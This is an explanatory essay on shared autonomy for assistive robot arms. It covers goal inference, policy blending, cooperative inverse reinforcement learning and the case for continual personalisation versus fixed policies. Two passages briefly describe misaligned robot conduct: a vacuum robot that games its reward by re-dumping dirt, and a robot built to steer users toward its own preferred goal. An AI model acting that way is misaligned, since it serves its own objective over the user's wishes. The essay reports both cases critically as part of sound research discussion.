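# Continual personalisation of assistive robots as a route to value alignment

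## Shared autonomy and value alignment in assistive robots

An assistive robot helps a person do physical tasks that disability, injury or age has made difficult. One common kind is an arm with six or seven joints that bolts to a wheelchair or table. Its user steers it with a joystick to pick up a cup or eat a meal. Many research systems use shared autonomy, in which the user gives a rough command, software estimates what the user is trying to do, and the arm's motion comes partly from each. Shared autonomy works only as well as the robot's estimate of what the person wants, and researchers disagree about how the robot should form this estimate. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for continual personalisation, in which the robot keeps updating its model of one user for as long as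 that person uses it. The main alternatives are a single policy (the rule by which a robot chooses its next action) built for everyone, and settings that users adjust for themselves.

### Steering an arm by joystick

Such an arm is hard to steer mostly because it needs more inputs than a joystick can supply at once. Placing a gripper takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and opening or closing the fingers adds a seventh. A two-axis joystick supplies two at a time, so the person has to switch between modes. One mode moves the hand left, right, forwards and back, another raises the hand and turns the wrist, and further modes cover the remaining rotations and the fingers. To fetch a cup, the person has to switch back and forth between modes, moving the arm a little in each. Roboticists use the term teleoperation for this kind of direct control without help from the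 robot.

Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed daily users of the JACO, a commercial assistive robot arm. The users said mode switching was a key problem because it took time and mental effort. Even able-bodied people spent about 17.4% of their time on it. Users were significantly more satisfied when software switched modes for them. A later project, *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation*, uses a large language model to switch modes, taking the user's corrections into account.

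*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared manual and automatic control of a robot arm among ten people with spinal cord injuries, in sessions of one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group steered the gripper themselves, direction by direction. The other group selected an object in a camera image, and the arm grasped it automatically. By the end, the two groups took about as long to finish the tasks. The automatic group put in significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied.

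In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues reported questionnaire scores from the same study. On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the modes, because the two groups had only ten people in total, nobody tried both modes, and the automatic group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.67, more than three times the gap. Both groups rated the arm highly, and in exit interviews participants thought they could benefit from its autonomy, though they also liked being in charge.

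In the 2010 scores, satisfaction fell as users needed more commands, strongly in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). The samples are small, so this is only a hint that people may forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's. It also matters that users in the automatic group still chose the object and gave up control only of the movement.

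How much manual control users want also depends on the task. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) compare the spinal-injury study with an experiment by You and Hauser, in which users with a complex motion problem in simulation preferred to click on the goal and leave the rest to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the conflicting results to task difficulty, arguing that people welcome a robot that takes over when steering is hard but are divided when it is easy.

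### Predicting a goal and blending control

Shared autonomy is meant to reduce the effort of operating a robot while leaving the person at the controls. Usually, the robot predicts the person's goal and then combines its own motion commands with theirs.

The robot begins with a list of goals. Suppose a cup and a bowl stand on the table and the robot has no reason to favour either, so that each has a probability of 0.5. The person pushes the joystick roughly towards the cup. The robot needs a model of how people steer, and from it takes two likelihoods: how probable this push would be if the person wanted the cup, say 0.7, and how probable if the person wanted the bowl, say 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

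P(cup) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

A second push of the same kind starts from there:

P(cup) = (0.70 × 0.7) / (0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

A push the other way, with the likelihoods swapped, would bring the figure back to 0.70. The person can therefore change their mind halfway, and the robot will follow after a push or two.

The 0.7 and the 0.3 have to come from somewhere. The usual assumption is that people steer noisily but sensibly, so that a push becomes less likely the further it departs from the best move towards the goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, write this as

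P(push | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost gives a weight of 0.7 to the angle between the push and the straight line to the goal, and 0.3 to the error in the strength of the push. In the model, β sets how closely people follow the best move. A single push changes the probabilities a lot when β is large and hardly at all when β is near zero.

Then comes the blend:

a = b·a_robot + (1 − b)·a_human

Here a_human is the motion the person commands, a_robot is the motion the robot computes towards the likeliest goal, and b is the blending weight, a number between 0 and 1. Designers choose the rule for b. In a simple rule, b is 0 when the two goals are equally likely and rises linearly to 1 when one is certain. A probability of 0.70 then gives b = 0.4, and 0.845 gives b = 0.69. Suppose the person steers straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, but the cup is ahead and to the left, so the robot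 alone would move 8 ahead and 6 to the left. At b = 0.4 the arm moves 9.2 ahead and 2.4 to the left. At b = 0.69 it moves 8.6 ahead and 4.1 to the left, even though the person is still steering straight ahead.

Dragan and Srinivasa named this scheme policy blending and showed that many older methods are versions of it with different rules for b. A force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles has a constant b. A robot that takes over for the final grasp has a b that jumps from 0 to 1. They proposed that b should depend on the robot's confidence, which in their experiment grew as the hand approached the predicted object.

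The experiment compared two such rules. The timid rule never gave the robot full control, while the aggressive rule let it take over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students guided a robot to grasp one of two objects, using an interface that tracked their bodies. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds on average, more than the 22.9 seconds that a hard task added over an easy one. The aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the experiment was designed so that the robot was wrong in half the trials. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that the aggressive rule would be faster if the robot erred in fewer than 16% of cases. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, some users still preferred the timid rule, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

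Much therefore depends on the prediction, and the path so far helps with it. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a rule that picks the object nearest the hand with a rule that measures how much of a detour the whole path would be for each object. The path rule identified the right object for significantly more of the time. The test put the nearest-object rule at some disadvantage because the target was always the farther object, but they estimated that the path rule would still have done better without that disadvantage.

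With blending, however, the robot does very little while it is unsure of the person's goal. Javdani and colleagues (2015) addressed this by treating the goal as a hidden part of the world in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. Exact solutions are feasible only for small POMDPs, so they used an approximation called hindsight optimization. For each motion the arm could make, the method calculates the cost of finishing the task from there for every goal, then averages those costs according to the current probabilities of the goals. The arm makes the motion with the lowest average. If the cup and the bowl are both at the left end of the table, the arm can start moving left while each still has a probability of 0.5. The method assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next move, so it gives no value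 to a motion whose only use would be to find out what the person wants.

Farhadi and colleagues still use the older scheme's Bayesian update and weighted sum, but they train a neural network to set b from the full set of probabilities and from the surroundings, such as the nearness of obstacles. Under their assumptions, the best b falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the space gets tighter. They report success rates 6.3% higher and paths 41% more efficient than those of earlier methods. They trained the network on simulated human input.

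None of this requires the robot to store information about its users. The probability rises to 0.845 during one reach, and the next morning it starts again from 0.5. Such a robot has a fixed policy, meaning that its parameters and stored knowledge do not change with use. It infers the goal anew each time, but only from the goals on its list.

### Value alignment for one robot and one user

Working out which object someone is reaching for is a small case of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on aims that match those of the people it serves. Specifying those aims in advance is hard. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The fault is in the reward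 function, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a proposal to have the robot learn the reward function instead of having designers specify it in advance. It models the interaction as a game between a person and a robot. At each step both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot has a probability distribution over its possible values and has to narrow it down by watching what the person does. Although the two share a reward, the robot should not copy the person's desires. If it sees someone head for the coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for that person, not to want coffee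 itself.

The cup and the bowl fit into this game, with θ taking two possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that assistance with a hidden goal is a special case of their game. But θ can represent much more than a choice of object. For instance, it could include how much a person minds a spill compared with a delay.

CIRL also gives the person a reason to teach, because both players receive more reward when the robot is better informed. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, assumes that people act as if no robot were there. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies CIRL to a simulated kitchen. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. The person waits a turn instead of adding spinach, and a robot that interprets the pause as deliberate infers that the meal is soup.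 With four possible recipes, a person who taught in this way and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot took the actions at face value.

Those results come from simulated people who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts. When Fisac and colleagues made the simulated person's behaviour much noisier, the figures dropped to 29% and 24%, and most of the advantage disappeared. Only experiments with users can show whether a tired person with a joystick teaches a robot in this way. The formal definition also keeps θ fixed for the whole game, so it does not cover people whose wishes change.

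Newman takes CIRL as the formal basis for assistance and adds the requirement that the robot identify the person's preference and carry it out, which is called assistive value alignment. The thesis defines value alignment itself as making sure that the robot's objectives and the person's agree, which leaves open whose preference they should follow. Under that broader definition, a robot could load the dishwasher in its own way until its owner gave in and did the same, because the two would then agree. Newman describes a robot that meets the added requirement as autonomous in its actions but subordinate in its goal. A conventional autonomous robot controls both its actions and its goal, while a white cane controls neither.

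The restriction adds little to CIRL mathematically, since the shared reward belongs to the person from the start, but it does exclude looser kinds of agreement. Newman's version of the game is also narrower in practice than the original. It takes the person's way of acting as given, since no designer can optimise that, and so reduces the game to a POMDP in which only the robot makes decisions. Newman then solves this with the same kind of approximation as hindsight optimization. This version leaves out deliberate teaching, so the robot has to learn from what people do anyway during a task.

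### Three things a robot can learn about a person

"Learning the user" can mean learning to read a person's signals, learning which tasks they do, or learning how they want those tasks done. Each affects a different part of the robot's calculation, though people often treat them as the same.

How a robot reads a user's signals depends on the likelihoods, which are 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some participants move one joint at a time, which their model of steering did not allow for. Suppose that someone's wrist pulls the stick towards the cup's side of the table, so that the pushes in the example have a probability of 0.4 when this person wants the cup and 0.6 when they want the bowl. Two such pushes should lower the probability of the cup to 0.31, but a robot with the standard likelihoods still arrives at 0.845 and gives strong help in the wrong direction. Dragan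 and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in a follow-up, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, that the blend should take account of the particular user. One calibration session may not be enough for this, at least where the input is muscle or brain activity. Such signals vary substantially within one user as well as between users, according to Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

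The tasks a person does affect both the robot's list of goals and their starting probabilities. If someone takes the cup nine mornings out of ten, the robot can start the cup's probability at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and a single push then raises it to 0.95. This knowledge concerns intent, the goal a person is pursuing at the moment, and a robot could build it from a simple record of past use.

How a person wants a task done is a matter of preference and belongs in the reward function. The goal of putting a mug on the desk does not determine whether the arm should carry it over the laptop or around it. Newman gives the example of a dishwasher. Manufacturers print advice on the best way to load one, but people still argue about it and do it their own way. A record of finished tasks is a weaker guide to these preferences because people accept results they would not have chosen.

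Evidence that people differ in one of these respects is not evidence that they differ in the others. An experiment could show that joystick habits vary widely without showing whether people disagree about where the bowls go. It can also be unclear which of the three explains a particular behaviour. A user who swings the mug out in a wide arc may have poor control of the stick, may be heading for something else at the far side of the desk, or may want the coffee kept well away from the laptop. The robot should change its likelihoods in the first case, its goal probabilities in the second and its reward function in the third.

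## The case for a robot that keeps learning its user

Newman concludes that designers cannot settle before delivery how a robot should read its user's signals, which tasks it should expect and how it should do them, and that only continual personalisation will work. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, had already reached much the same conclusion for robot arms that people steer by joystick. Losey later sat on Newman's thesis committee, so the two lines of work are not wholly independent.

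1. A robot can help only if it works out what this particular person wants. Newman makes this part of what assistance means. Jonnavittula and Losey start with a robot that knows neither which task the user has in mind nor how to do it.
2. People differ in how they act and in what they prefer. In an example from Jonnavittula and Losey, one user drives the arm straight at a coffee cup and another takes a roundabout route to stay clear of obstacles. Newman points out that people can load a dishwasher by material or by size, and that both ways are valid.
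3. No training set covers everyone. Newman describes the range of human preferences as almost boundless. Jonnavittula and Losey say something similar about goals: sooner or later the user will reach for something the robot did not expect.
4. Preferences drift. According to Newman, what one person wants may change over several sessions, sometimes completely.
5. What people do during a task shows what they want now, at little extra cost to them. This is Newman's premise, and Jonnavittula and Losey add that people repeat the tasks that matter to them every day, so a robot soon has plenty of examples.

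The conclusion is that the robot should keep learning from the individual.

A robot that studied its user for a week and then stopped would satisfy the first three premises. The case for continuing to learn also depends on people changing their minds or taking up new tasks, and on the evidence being easy enough to keep collecting.

The second premise also requires that people differ in too many ways for a few presets to cover. *Improving through Interaction (2026)* reports that differences in how people want a task done can significantly affect how efficiently a person and a robot work together. But it also cites assembly tasks in which robots improved efficiency by sorting users into clusters, which is much less demanding than building a model for each person.

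The claim that users' preferences drift over time has the least support. Newman switched a simulated user's preference at a set point, which shows how an algorithm handles a change but not how often people change. *Responsible Personalisation (2026)* describes users as constantly evolving, and gives this as one reason it is hard for a robot to build a reliable model of them. If people change quickly, a robot has more reason to keep learning, but its model of the user is also less likely to be accurate.

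### How a wrong model works against the user

If a robot misjudges what its user wants while working alone, it might put a bowl on the wrong shelf. Under shared autonomy, where the user and the robot control an arm together, the same mistake affects how the arm moves while the user is steering. The user then has to steer against it, which can be worse than having no help.

Jonnavittula and Losey illustrate this with a user who steers a robot arm to open a drawer. The arm runs standard shared-autonomy software that is programmed with only two goals, a notepad and a tape measure. The notepad lies next to the drawer and both are in front of the robot, so at first the arm moves the right way. By the time the user turns towards the drawer, the software has assigned most of the probability to the notepad, and it keeps pulling the arm there. The user keeps pushing towards the drawer, the software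 never returns control, and the arm gets stuck. Without assistance, the user could open the drawer. Jonnavittula and Losey present this as a representative failure, but they did not measure how often it happens because they left this software out of their trials of new tasks.

It may seem odd that the software becomes surer of the notepad as the user steers away from it. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, trace the problem to the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, which compares the listed goals only with one another. Suppose the two goals start level, and a push towards the drawer has a likelihood of 0.02 if the person wants the notepad and 0.005 if they want the tape measure. Neither goal explains the push well. But the notepad explains it four times better, so after rescaling its probability is

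0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.80

A second similar push raises this to 0.94 and a third to 0.985. After the third push, the simple linear rule for the blending weight b has the software supplying 97% of the motion. Zurek and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation when they moved an arm along an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, which left the user with no control under this kind of rule.

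Where the arm gets stuck follows from the blend. Suppose the person and the software each command a speed proportional to the distance left to their own goal. The two commands cancel when

distance left to the drawer = b × distance between the drawer and the notepad

With the drawer handle 30 centimetres from the notepad and b at 0.6, the arm stops 18 centimetres short of the handle. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) proved in *SARI* that the error stays within a limit of this form when the robot gives full weight to the wrong goal. A person who pushes harder will get closer, but assistance is supposed to save that effort. Designers can also cap b, as Jonnavittula and colleagues did in one of their studies, but the cap also limits the help when the robot guesses correctly.

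Jonnavittula and colleagues point out that a robot with a closed list gives the same wrong help however many times the user opens the drawer. This is their main reason for wanting the robot to learn.

However, a robot can avoid the deadlock without remembering anyone. Zurek and colleagues score each goal by how well it explains the person's path, without comparing it with the other goals. If every goal scores badly, the robot gives the person full control. The robot needs a lasting memory only for their next step, in which it asks for demonstrations of the new task and adds the task to the list.

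In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model uses a description of the scene to propose new goals as the task goes on, rather than choosing from a closed list. For example, cleaning a plate becomes a candidate once the arm has picked up a sponge. If the person's commands fit none of the proposals, the robot returns control to them. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier methods. The system learns from the user's earlier steering to refine its movements, but it can propose a new goal without any personal history.

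The drawer example is therefore better evidence against closed lists than for continual personalisation. A general system of this kind might guess that someone facing a drawer wants to open it. It has much less information for guessing which drawer this person keeps the spoons in, or whether they like the arm to approach from the left.

### Evidence from the task itself

Researchers usually learn preferences ex situ, meaning beforehand or away from the task. They might show many people two paths for a simulated lunar lander or a self-driving car, ask which is better, then pool the answers and train a model to predict them. Newman notes that this approach has worked well for large language models, but prefers evidence gathered in situ, while the person is doing the task.

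One reason is the burden of collecting the data. These methods need many answers, and there is a lot to ask about household tasks. Homes contain different objects, and people have particular feelings about some of them. Newman gives the example of expensive crystal glasses received as a wedding present. The order of the steps can matter too. Some people put empty plates on the table before a dinner party, while others fill the plates before serving them. A questionnaire covering all this would be very long, and much of it would concern objects the person does not own.

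Another reason is that the user's answers may be wrong. Someone who chooses between two pictures of a dishwasher is predicting what they would want in front of a real one, and Newman says there is no guarantee that the prediction is correct. Working with the robot may also change what people want. A person might find that the robot is slow and clumsy with the top shelf, and start to prefer the lower one for things they need in a hurry. They could not have stated this preference beforehand.

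In situ evidence includes joystick input, gaze and corrections, where the person undoes or changes something the robot did, such as by moving a misplaced bowl. Newman argues that people do these things during the task anyway, and that their behaviour is informative because they have a goal. Most robots do not yet learn this way. *PARAssist (2026)* notes that users often must give explicit examples of their preferences, in words or by demonstration. It also describes an exception, a robot that watched people do their part of a shared task, such as making a pizza, and learned their preferred order of work.

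The claim that users can provide this evidence with little effort is more convincing for gaze than for corrections. To provide gaze data, the user only has to wear or face a camera. Correcting the robot is harder, because many people who need an assistive arm have trouble reaching for things, and some of them could not move the bowl at all. Newman's simulated users correct every misplaced object, which real users may not do.

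The robot can also stop receiving evidence from the joystick. Jonnavittula and Losey observe that people may stop steering once they trust the robot to recognise the task, and say their method does not account for this. When someone stops steering, the robot cannot tell from the joystick whether they are content or have given up.

Newman also accepts that behaviour during a task probably reflects what people want at that moment more than what they value in general, and suggests combining observation with interviews. The argument for in situ evidence therefore counts against relying on questionnaires alone, but not against asking users a simple question when the robot arrives.

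### Learning once and learning continually

Suppose a technician trains a robot on its first week with a new user and then leaves it alone. The robot's policy is personalised to that user, but it no longer changes. Jonnavittula and Losey use nearly the same example to explain why one round of training is not enough, because the user will inevitably do something new over the next week. Their robot therefore stores a record of every session and retrains between sessions.

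An invented example shows how much continued learning could matter. A robot puts away cups, and 60% of users want them on the top shelf while 40% want them below. Each user has 30 sessions of 10 cups, or 300 placements. The robot starts by putting cups on the top shelf because most users want them there. Whenever it is wrong, the user moves the cup, and the robot always infers the reason correctly.

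A robot that always follows its default makes no errors for 60% of users and 300 for each of the 40% who want cups below, an average of 120 per user. If it learns within a session but forgets overnight, it makes one error per session for each of those users, and the average falls to 12. If it remembers between sessions, it makes only one error in total for each of them, an average of 0.4.

Now suppose that every user's preference flips after session 15. A robot that learned once and stopped gets all 150 of the remaining placements wrong. One that is still learning gets one wrong. Over all 30 sessions, the average errors per user are:

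| Robot | Preference stays the same | Preference flips after session 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the default | 120 | 150 |
| Learns afresh each session | 12 | 15 |
| Learns once, then stops | 0.4 | 150.4 |
| Keeps learning | 0.4 | 1.4 |

When preferences are stable, learning within a session removes 108 of the 120 errors, and a robot with a fixed policy can learn this way. Memory removes nearly all of the other 12.

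The robot that learns once is the riskiest of the three that learn, because it works very well for users whose preferences stay the same but does as badly as the default when preferences change. If a share f of users flip their preferences and the rest keep theirs, it averages 0.4 + 150f errors, while the robot that forgets overnight averages 12 + 3f. The robot that forgets overnight therefore makes fewer errors on average once f exceeds about 8%. Someone who accepts that preferences differ but doubts that a robot can keep up with them might reasonably prefer it.

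These figures optimistically assume that users correct every error and that the robot interprets every correction properly. Memory is more valuable when users correct only some errors. Suppose they move one misplaced cup in five, and the robot learns nothing from the cups they leave. With stable preferences, the robot that remembers makes about 2 errors on average, while the one that forgets overnight makes about 54 because its users have to teach it again every day. If the robot instead treats a lack of correction as approval, a user who is too tired to move misplaced cups will teach it that they are in the right place.

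A robot that learns from its user can do worse than a fixed default if it misreads the user's responses. Suppose it puts each cup where the user's response to the last one seemed to point, and misreads 3% of responses. It will make about 9 errors in 300 placements, whatever the user wants, which is far fewer than the default's 120. But if 98% of people want cups on top, the default makes only 6 errors on average. With this simple rule, the learning robot makes fewer errors than the default only when the share of responses it misreads is smaller than the share of people who disagree with the default.

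A more careful robot could wait for two contrary responses in a row before changing shelves. If it misreads responses at random, it will make about 0.6 errors on average, again fewer than the default's 6. But it usually makes a second error when the user really does change their mind. If only one person in a thousand wants cups below, the default again makes fewer errors, averaging 0.3. Waiting does not help if the robot misreads the user systematically, as it would with someone who wants the cups below but cannot bend down to put them there.

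A robot that updates too cautiously loses the benefit of continuing to learn. For example, a robot might count every response it has ever had and follow the majority. When the preference flips after session 15, it has 150 responses in favour of the old shelf, and the new ones cannot outnumber them in the 150 placements that remain. The robot therefore gets all 150 wrong, as does the robot that stopped learning, even though it updates its count after every cup.

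A robot has to give old evidence less weight, as well as collect new evidence, to follow a changing preference. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot keeps the records of all its sessions, which suits a user who takes up new tasks better than one who reverses an old preference. How quickly a robot should reduce the weight of its records depends on how often people change their minds at home, which neither Newman nor Jonnavittula and Losey measured.

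## The case for a fixed policy, and for letting users set their own preferences

Supporters of a fixed policy can point to a large model, trained once on data from many people and places, that responds to each user's commands. Such a model is much better than the default robot in the cup example. Another alternative to continual learning is to let users say what they want or adjust the robot's help themselves.

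### Sharing control with a frozen model

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) let people share control of a robot arm with one such model, π0.5, without changing its parameters. The model moves the arm on its own unless the person pushes the gamepad's stick, in which case software blends the person's command with the model's, where b is again the robot's share.

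Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for b. Under the takeover rule, any push on the stick sets b to 0, which gives the person full control. Equal blending sets it to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle A between the two commands:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos A))

This gives b = 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed. At 60 degrees b is still 0.95, so a person who wants a slightly different path has little influence and has to push back against the model to regain control. None of the rules needs a list of goals, which removes the cause of the deadlock at the drawer. But if the model steers left around an obstacle while the person steers right, the blended motion may run into it.

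Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also tried it on two real ones, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. They did not know which rule was active. The success rates were:

| Control | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Gamepad alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Angle rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
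| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the gamepad alone, and people reported less workload and steered for less than half the time. In simulation, only the angle rule was significantly better. Equal blending brought no improvement there, and Zhou and colleagues note that one task required a sustained push against the model's motion. The study is good evidence that a frozen model can help people it has no data on, even when it usually fails by itself. The gamepad was at some disadvantage, though, because participants watched the real arm through a webcam. An expert in the same room as the arm completed three other tasks every time with the gamepad alone.

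*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model to infer what the user wants rather than to produce the movements. In the paper's example, a person steers a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is nearer, but the pot is the more likely target because pasta is cooked in one. Casper uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to list the plausible actions in a scene. A second model uses recent images and the robot's movements to pick one. The software runs this second step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The robot says the suggestion aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If they accept, the robot carries out the step by itself.

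Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper for multi-step household tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they steered without help, and took an average of 218.5 seconds instead of 256.0. Two older methods, based on distance and Bayes' rule, succeeded only 40.3% and 45.0% of the time, even though Casper supplied the type of action and they only had to choose the object. They failed because they lacked common-sense knowledge about objects such as pasta and pots, and this knowledge is the same for every user. At least some of the errors that seem to call for a personal model probably have the same cause.

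Fu and colleagues object that Casper commits to a single guess and stops sharing control once the user accepts it. They add that systems built on a frozen policy may struggle with tasks unlike those the policy was trained on.

Diffusion copilots correct individual commands without inferring the user's goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) collected 10 million examples of a trained software expert's actions in each environment and removed all information about the expert's goals. It then added random noise to the actions and trained a neural network to remove it. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), the copilot partly obscures the user's command with noise, then uses such a network to turn it into something closer to what an expert would do. Adding more noise brings the result closer to the expert's action but preserves less of the user's command.

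A simplified case shows how much of the command survives. Suppose that expert commands in some situation follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, in units where pure noise has a standard deviation of 1. Let k be the fraction of the signal's power that the copilot leaves to the user's command, so that k = 1 means no noise. If the user departs from the average expert command, the share of that departure that remains, on average, is

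k·s² / (k·s² + 1 − k)

At k = 0.5, the user keeps half of their departure from what experts do where experts vary a lot (s = 1), but only 4% where experts all do nearly the same thing (s = 0.2). Someone with a tremor needs this correction, but it is less welcome to someone who has a reason to do what no expert did, because the copilot cannot distinguish a tremor from a deliberate choice. *To the Noise and Back* reports that one copilot, with no model of any individual user, improved the performance of a variety of users while preserving their intentions.

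There is also some direct evidence that personal data can be unnecessary. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2017), in *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, were surprised to find that fitting a model to a user's own data did not affect whether it was useful. But their model described how the person and machine move together, so the result is weak evidence about preferences, such as where a user wants the bowls.

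The result that counts most against frozen models comes from a case study by Zhou and colleagues. A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, very experienced with robot arms, used large joysticks and buttons that he operated with his shoulders. With the model's help he was 15.5% faster on the real arm than when he steered alone, and equally successful. Yet he rated his workload at 27.5 out of 100 when steering alone and between 36.7 and 44.2 with help, and ranked unaided steering first. The study covers only one user, who had no training with the shared system. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such systems should adapt to users' expertise and preferences, though an off switch might have been enough for this user.

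### Whether people learn a stable robot more easily

A person who knows how a robot responds can work around its faults. If the robot changes overnight, they may lose some of that skill. A fixed policy leaves the adapting to the user, who may be better at it than the robot.

People can adapt quickly to a robot. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants worked with a robotic hand that partly controlled itself. Their average trial time fell from 306.1 seconds to 251.3 on the second attempt and 234.8 on the third, a 23.3% improvement overall. The researchers also compared three versions of the hand's policy in varied order, so the participants' skill apparently carried over from one version to another. That weakens the case for never changing the robot, at least where the changes are modest.

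*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot designed to use people's willingness to adapt. The robot assumes that when it moves towards a different goal from the user's, the user will switch to its goal with a certain probability, called their adaptability, and otherwise insist on their own. It estimates this probability from the user's joystick input, then weighs the value of the better goal against the penalty for disagreeing. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement lost 0.32 points. Three steps therefore lose 0.96 points, just under the one point gained by reaching the better goal, and a fourth brings the loss above that gain. If the user is stubborn, the robot soon scores higher by switching to the user's goal.

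The 51 participants used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. One group used the mutually adapting robot, a second used a robot that followed the user's choice, and a third used one that ignored the user and always went for the better bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues call the third robot's policy "fixed", but the fixed policies defended here do respond to the user. The mutually adapting robot's policy is also fixed in this wider sense, because the researchers computed it in advance.

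Of the 16 people with the mutually adapting robot, 12 took the better bottle at least once in three trials, and 9 did so in the last trial. Of the 17 whose robot followed them, 15 kept their original choice throughout. People trusted the adapting robot significantly more than the one that ignored them. They trusted it about as much as the one that followed them, although a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a difference.

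The experiment shows that people will change their plans within minutes to suit a robot. Many had little reason to resist, because the bottles were interchangeable and the researchers had told them the robot had "a mind of its own". Someone who cares which cup they drink from may be less willing to adapt. A robot that steers them to a different cup also fails Newman's requirement that it carry out the person's preference rather than its own.

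Those who favour learning can reply that fixing a robot's policy does not stop the user's behaviour from changing. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) assumes that different people adapt to the same robot in different ways, and that each person's way of adapting changes over time, so the robot has to keep adapting too. In the user studies, a robot that had first trained with simulated people could coordinate with real ones in less than 20 minutes.

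People can also adapt to a system that is itself changing. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that learned from its users' feedback. To test whether the 12 users were also adapting, the researchers ran the learned interface on input people had produced with the ordinary one. It performed worse than on input produced with the learned interface. The users had adapted to the learned interface specifically, and this improved the results.

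A stable interface is also of limited value if it suits the user badly. In *First Contact* (2022), people got better at using a given interface over ten attempts, but they learned more slowly and ended up worse with a randomly chosen interface than with one that an algorithm was optimising. The optimised interface also stayed the same for ten attempts at a time. A learning robot could likewise update only between sessions, as Jonnavittula and Losey's does, so that it never changes halfway through a task.

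### Showing users what the robot has inferred

A changing robot may be easier to live with if users can see what it has inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* with 25 people who used a joystick and a robot arm to fill shelves and sort recycling. The robot inferred goals the same way throughout, but in some conditions users also learned the inferred goal from a screen or a voice. All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the inferred goal was correct, and also reduced the number of times the robot switched between goals. Because the inference method had not changed, the improvement must have come from the users, who could notice a mistake and steer more clearly.

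Showing participants more information did not reliably help. For the simple shelving task, 52% of participants liked best the displays that gave a confidence score for every candidate object. For the cluttered sorting task, only 16% liked these best, and 48% preferred a single box around the most likely object. This simpler display was the only one that significantly raised trust, and it did so only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

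The robot can also reveal its inference by the way it moves. When two objects lie in the same direction, the shortest path to one looks much like the shortest path to the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, therefore gave the robot credit for clear movements as well as efficient ones. The score for clarity is

log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | likeliest other goal)

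where the probabilities come from a model of how people steer. A movement equally suited to both goals scores zero, so the robot swings out a little to the side of the object it is going for.

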